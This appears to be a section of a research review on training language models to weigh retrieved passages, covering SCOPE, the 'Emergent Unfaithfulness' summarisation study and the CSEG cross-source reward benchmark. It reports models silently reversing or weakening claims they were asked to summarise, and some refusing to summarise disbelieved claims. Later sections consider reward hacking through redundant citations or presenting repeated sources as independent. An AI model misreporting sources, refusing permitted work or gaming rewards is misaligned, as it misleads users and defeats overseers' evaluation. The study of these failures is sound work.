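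The same method could have the opposite effect on models that don't reason first. The ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 1% to 4% of the questions on three other datasets before training, and 100% afterwards. GRPO can reinforce a refusal only if one appears among the eight replies it compares, so if the first stage had eliminated refusals, the second stage had none to reinforce.

Results were better when the model first learned to imitate GPT-4's answers and refusals. On ASQA, where the passages were sufficient for 64% of the questions, the model answered 72% after this imitation stage and 57% after the GRPO stage that followed.

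### Learning when to trust the context

A misleading passage can make a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise be right. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow et al., 2026) measured this by testing models on 1,000 questions under four conditions: alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with irrelevant text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.9% on the questions alone to 84.5% with misleading hints, and Seed 1.8's fell from 93.3% to 56.7%.

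A model trained to resist misleading hints can learn to ignore all hints, including correct ones. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on misleading cases alone, its accuracy rose slightly with misleading hints but collapsed with correct ones.

Their alternative, selective context preference optimization (SCOPE), starts from questions that a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly when given a misleading hint. A correct response is preferred, and the model's own wrong response is rejected. The same two responses appear under all four conditions, each of which supplies a quarter of the training.

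The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly on its own and counted how many it got wrong when given a misleading hint. SCOPE cut this share from 35.0% to 16.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 20.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy did not fall in any of the other three conditions. Using unmatched or random pairs instead gave much worse results.

However, the preferred response is the same under every condition, so a model could satisfy all of these pairs without using the context. Crossed pairs of passages and answers prevent this because the label changes with the passage. The best evidence that SCOPE's models still used the context is that they stayed accurate when given correct hints, since a model that did not use the hints would have lost whatever help the correct ones gave.

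SCOPE also rewards truth rather than faithfulness to the supplied evidence. When a hint is misleading, the preferred response is the one that contradicts it, and a faithfulness reward would reverse that label. Preferring the true answer is reasonable for an exam question with a known answer, but it would be a mistake if the user had asked for a summary of the hint.

### Reporting a passage that the model disbelieves

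If Passage R wrongly named the gas as oxygen, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write such summaries in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, using 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large research project. One contains a claim that models generally treat as true, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contains a claim they generally treat as false, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

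The researchers asked 22 models, including intermediate versions from training, to summarise each document in one sentence. A separate language model judged whether each summary reported the claim unaltered. The main measure is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful summaries of believed claims} - \text{faithful summaries of disbelieved claims}$$

Every model faithfully reported a higher percentage of the claims it believed than of those it disbelieved, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully reporting 99.0% of believed claims and 66.7% of disbelieved ones. Larger models often had larger gaps. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The gaps were close to zero on contested political, moral and scientific questions, where the models presumably had no firm belief.

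Some summaries reversed the document's claim without telling the reader. One document reported as a finding that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o wrote that the study had found consistent evidence refuting this, even though the prompt told it to report only what the document stated.

The gap also includes failures that a reader can see. Claude Sonnet did not faithfully report about 33% of the disbelieved claims. Refusals made up 19 of those 33 percentage points, and about six more were summaries of false facts or mathematics that reported the claim and then added a correction. Most of its gap is therefore not silent rewriting, although Zahraei and colleagues' term, "alignment-induced unfaithfulness", covers all of these failures.

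Silent reversals may also be rare outside these templates. Seven models summarised 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, and 37% to 46% of their summaries were unfaithful with the ordinary prompt. The models most often weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". They reversed a claim only twice in 4,592 responses across two prompts.

### Whether to report, correct or do both

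One reason to report a source as written is that readers can't judge it without knowing what it contains. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of extracting information from clinical notes, where software should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge. A summary that silently corrects a bad study also makes the study look better than it is. And sometimes the model is wrong, perhaps because the document is newer than its training data, in which case silently correcting the document removes accurate information.

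The case for correcting false evidence is strongest when the user wants advice or a fact. Zahraei and colleagues agree that a model should intervene if someone asks whether to drink bleach. They limit their argument to requests to report what a source contains.

Retrieval-augmented generation often falls between the two. A user who asks why dough rises didn't choose Passage R and may never see it. If the gas in R is wrong, an answer faithful to R gives that user a false explanation. But if a user uploads documents and asks what they contain, correcting oxygen to carbon dioxide would misreport them.

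The available tests embody different choices: *ContextualJudgeBench* favours the faithful answer, while RAG-RewardBench's pairs with false documents favour the true one.

One way to serve both kinds of user is to report the claim and add a separate disclaimer:

> According to the passage, yeast gives off oxygen. [Note: the gas is carbon dioxide.]

Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful, but they count an answer that states the claim and then corrects it with "however" as unfaithful. The distinction is narrow, since in both cases the reader learns what the source contains and that the model's answer contradicts it.

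Forbidding disclaimers can make a model's summaries less faithful. The researchers instructed models to report only the document's content, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement. This helped most models, but Gemma-3 12B had been using disclaimers to report claims about social groups that it disbelieved. Under the instruction, the disclaimers disappeared, and its rate of faithful summaries for those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

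Rewards can discourage disclaimers too. A reward equal to the share of supported sentences would give the oxygen answer 0.5, because R supports the report but not the note. Repeating the mistake without the note would score 1. To avoid this, a developer could score the two parts separately, checking the report against the passage and the note against reliable knowledge.

The training pair also has to include the request. If the request is "Summarise this passage", the reward model should prefer the answer that names oxygen. If it is "Which gas makes dough rise?", a developer may want the model to prefer the answer that names carbon dioxide, or the one with a disclaimer. Including both requests with the same passage would stop the model from learning to always prefer repeating the passage's error or always prefer correcting it.

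### How preference training affects the gap

Zahraei and colleagues measured the problem at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open family of models whose developers released versions from each stage. Between supervised training and DPO, the gap grew from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the eight-billion-parameter model and from 4.2 to 31.2 points in the 70-billion-parameter model. On safety-related documents with disbelieved claims, the share of the larger model's summaries with silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

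Tulu 3's reward model usually prefers faithful answers to unfaithful ones. The researchers used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document, in two formats, and compared their scores.

| Type of claim | Pairs | Faithful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | 612 | 97.4% |
| Safety-related claims, overall | 772 | 78.6% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 104 | 50.0% |
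| Negative claims about a social group | 360 | 93.9% |
| Facts and mathematics, overall | 496 | 78.0% |
| False statements of fact | 104 | 23.1% |
| Hard mathematics | 282 | 95.7% |

Results varied widely within the safety category. On health misinformation, the reward model was no better than chance at preferring the faithful response. On false statements of fact, it usually preferred the unfaithful one, so danger can't be the only explanation. A general reward model should favour true statements, but in these pairs the response that is faithful to the evidence is false.

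The templates made the pairs easy to compare, but they may make the reward model look better than it is. When the researchers used real model outputs on safety-related documents instead, the unfaithful outputs scored slightly higher on average than the faithful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Many of the unfaithful outputs were fluent, well-organised corrections, and the reward model may have been rewarding their quality.

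Zahraei and colleagues also trained their own models with and without safety-related data. Removing the data lowered the gap after DPO only slightly overall, from 21.8 to 20.2 points, but lowered it from 40.4 to 32.9 on safety-related documents. Safety training contributes to the problem on those documents, but most of the gap remained without it.

They then rebuilt the DPO pairs for the eight-billion-parameter Tulu model so that the preferred response was a faithful summary of a disbelieved claim and the rejected response was an unfaithful one. After training on 1,119 of these pairs, the gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 after standard DPO, and 86.7% of the model's summaries of disbelieved claims were faithful, up from 74.1%.

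The rebuilt pairs avoided most of the harm done by the standard ones, but they didn't improve on the supervised model that the researchers started with. Under the same test conditions, that model had a gap of only 6.3 points and reported 88.4% of disbelieved claims faithfully. Zahraei and colleagues also didn't test the new model's safety or general ability, so it may lack the improvements that standard DPO was supposed to add.

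### Sources that repeat or contradict one another

An answer can be faithful to each passage it cites and still misrepresent the evidence as a whole. It may treat three web pages as independent sources when they all repeat one press release, or cite two pages that agree and ignore a third that doesn't.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, looked for such problems in 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All the answers had passed Yuanbao's own correctness check, but 33.2% relied on several citations that lacked independent origins, and another 12.5% overlooked a conflict between sources.

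In the Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG) method, a judge checks an answer in six layers. The judge stops at the first layer the answer fails and labels the answer with that layer's number. An answer that passes every layer it reaches is labeled 7.

| Layer | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a real, on-topic document for a main claim |
| 2 | Support the claim with at least two cited sources |
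| 3 | Draw that support from at least two independent origins |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the retrieved sources |
| 5 | If sources agree, avoid overstating or understating them; if they conflict, name which source takes which position |
| 6 | If sources conflict, weigh their authority, date and consistency |

Suppose Passage R and an independent textbook credit yeast, and an old baking manual credits air beaten in by kneading. An answer that cites R and the textbook but ignores the manual gets a 4. To get a 7, an answer must attribute each explanation to its source and give a good reason for preferring one, such as the manual's age. An answer can also pass the sixth layer by explaining that the evidence isn't good enough to decide and saying what is missing.

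CSEG is less favorable to abstention when no passage is relevant. Its first layer requires a factual claim with a citation, so "None of the passages explains why dough rises" would apparently get a 1, the same as an invented answer. The order of the layers is also poorly suited to a training reward. An answer that cites three copies of a press release gets a 3, higher than the 2 given to an answer that cites one authoritative study, so a model could raise its reward by adding redundant citations.

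### Building 1,160 test cases without obvious clues

Ordinary search results contain too few hard cases to test every layer. Only 21 of the 256 Yuanbao answers acknowledged a conflict and reached the later checks on how they handled it. Zhao and colleagues therefore used real questions and search results, but added documents when they needed a conflict or an independent source. They then had a language model rewrite the answer, without changing the documents, to fail at a chosen layer or pass them all.

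They built 1,856 cases this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked that each answer reached the intended outcome, and then GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tried to reproduce every intermediate decision. Human experts reviewed the remaining cases and removed doubtful ones, along with some that were easy for nearly every system. The final test has 1,160 cases. Two judges agreed on 692 of them, and the other 468 rely on a single judge's decision.

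The inserted documents often determine the correct label. If a reward model could recognise them, it could guess whether the sources conflict without comparing their claims. Zhao and colleagues found several clues of this kind and tried to remove them:

- Inserted documents were short and clean, with dates in a standard format. A simple handwritten rule based on these features found 90.5% of them with no false alarms. After the researchers matched each document to the formatting of the real ones around it, the rule found none.
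- Documents added at the end of the list were easy to spot by their numbers, and cutting a long input to fit sometimes removed them all. The researchers moved them to random positions and renumbered the whole list.
- Cases with a conflict needed more insertions than other cases. The researchers now add the same number to every case, normally two, making up the difference with on-topic documents that don't address the main claim.
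- About 81% of early answers that failed the sixth layer used emphatic language, so a reward model could have learned to penalise tone. The researchers required neutral wording instead.

These controls are unusually thorough, and other developers who build preference pairs from inserted passages could copy them. But a trained model might still detect the insertions even if one handwritten rule cannot. The answers are also rewritten text, so a reward model might learn wording associated with particular failures.

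### Training with the six-layer judgement

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as reward models on 4,607 constructed cases, built from questions not in the test. The models judge one layer at a time and write out their reasoning. They first learned to imitate correct judgements from the larger Qwen3-32B, then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching correct verdicts themselves.

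The smaller model's accuracy on the exact label rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. Among the untrained models in the comparison, only GLM-5.3-Flash did better, at 86.6%, but it is 80 times larger and generated 6.4 times as much text per judgement, which matters when a training run needs hundreds of thousands of judgements.

The researchers also compared the constructed cases with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote naturally to the same questions and documents. When they trained reward models with GRPO alone on equal amounts of data, using the constructed cases instead of the natural answers raised accuracy by 12.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The natural answers included 2,636 examples for the first layer but only 72 on attributing conflicting positions to their sources, while the constructed set had roughly 976 per layer.

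The comparison favours the constructed data, though, because the test cases came from the same procedure. Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with how those cases look. A set of human-labelled natural answers, with enough conflicts to test the later layers, would show how much of the gain carries over.

To see whether the reward improves an answering model, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed search results. The smaller reward model gave each answer a label $y$ from 1 to 7, which became a reward of $(y - 1)/6$. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions from before and after training.

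| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |
| **Mean label** | **2.83** | **4.19** |

The share of answers with labels from 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. With a less accurate reward model, the share was about ten percentage points lower, so accuracy on the test seems to matter for training.

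Much of the rise in the mean label came from more answers citing at least one relevant document. Before training, 36% of answers failed the first layer, and afterwards 4% did. Among answers that passed, the mean label rose from 3.88 to 4.32. If those answers had kept their original mix of labels, the fall in first-layer failures alone would have produced about two-thirds of the overall gain. The model got better at handling evidence across sources, but by less than a reader might infer from the headline figures. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the accuracy of its answers changed.

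The scores could also be inflated. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers using the same six layers as the reward model, so an answer that exploits a weakness in the layers' wording could get too high a score from both. Zhao and colleagues describe a check for one such problem. If all the support in the retrieved documents comes from one origin, no truthful answer can get more than a 3, so a higher label means either that the judge made a mistake or that the answering model has learned to present repeated information as independent confirmation. They report no result for this check, so it is unclear how many of the answers that moved above 3 deserved the higher score.
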